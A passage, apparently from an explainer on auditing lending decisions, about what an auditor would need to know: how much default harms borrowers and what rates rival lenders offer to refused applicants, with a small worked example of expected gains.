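The auditor would then need to know what default costs the borrower. A lender's records show only how much money it failed to recover, which let Coots and colleagues compare losses on loans to different groups. The auditor would have to look for damage to a borrower's credit, seized wages or the loss of a home in credit files, court records or surveys. Some of these losses would have happened without the loan, so the auditor would need to compare defaulters with similar people who didn't get one. For the neighbourhood thresholds, the auditor would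 mainly need to find out whether a default harms a borrower more than about four or five times as much as repaying helps.

Finally, the auditor would need to know what other lenders offer. With default valued at −2, a middle-band applicant expects to gain 0.25 from a loan at 25% interest. If another lender would charge them 28%, they would expect to gain 0.16 after a refusal, so the refusal lowers their expected gain by only 0.09. An audit that ignored the second lender would overstate the harm almost threefold. A single lender's records can't show where refused applicants went next. Credit-bureau files usually show whether they borrowed elsewhere, but often not the interest rate they paid.
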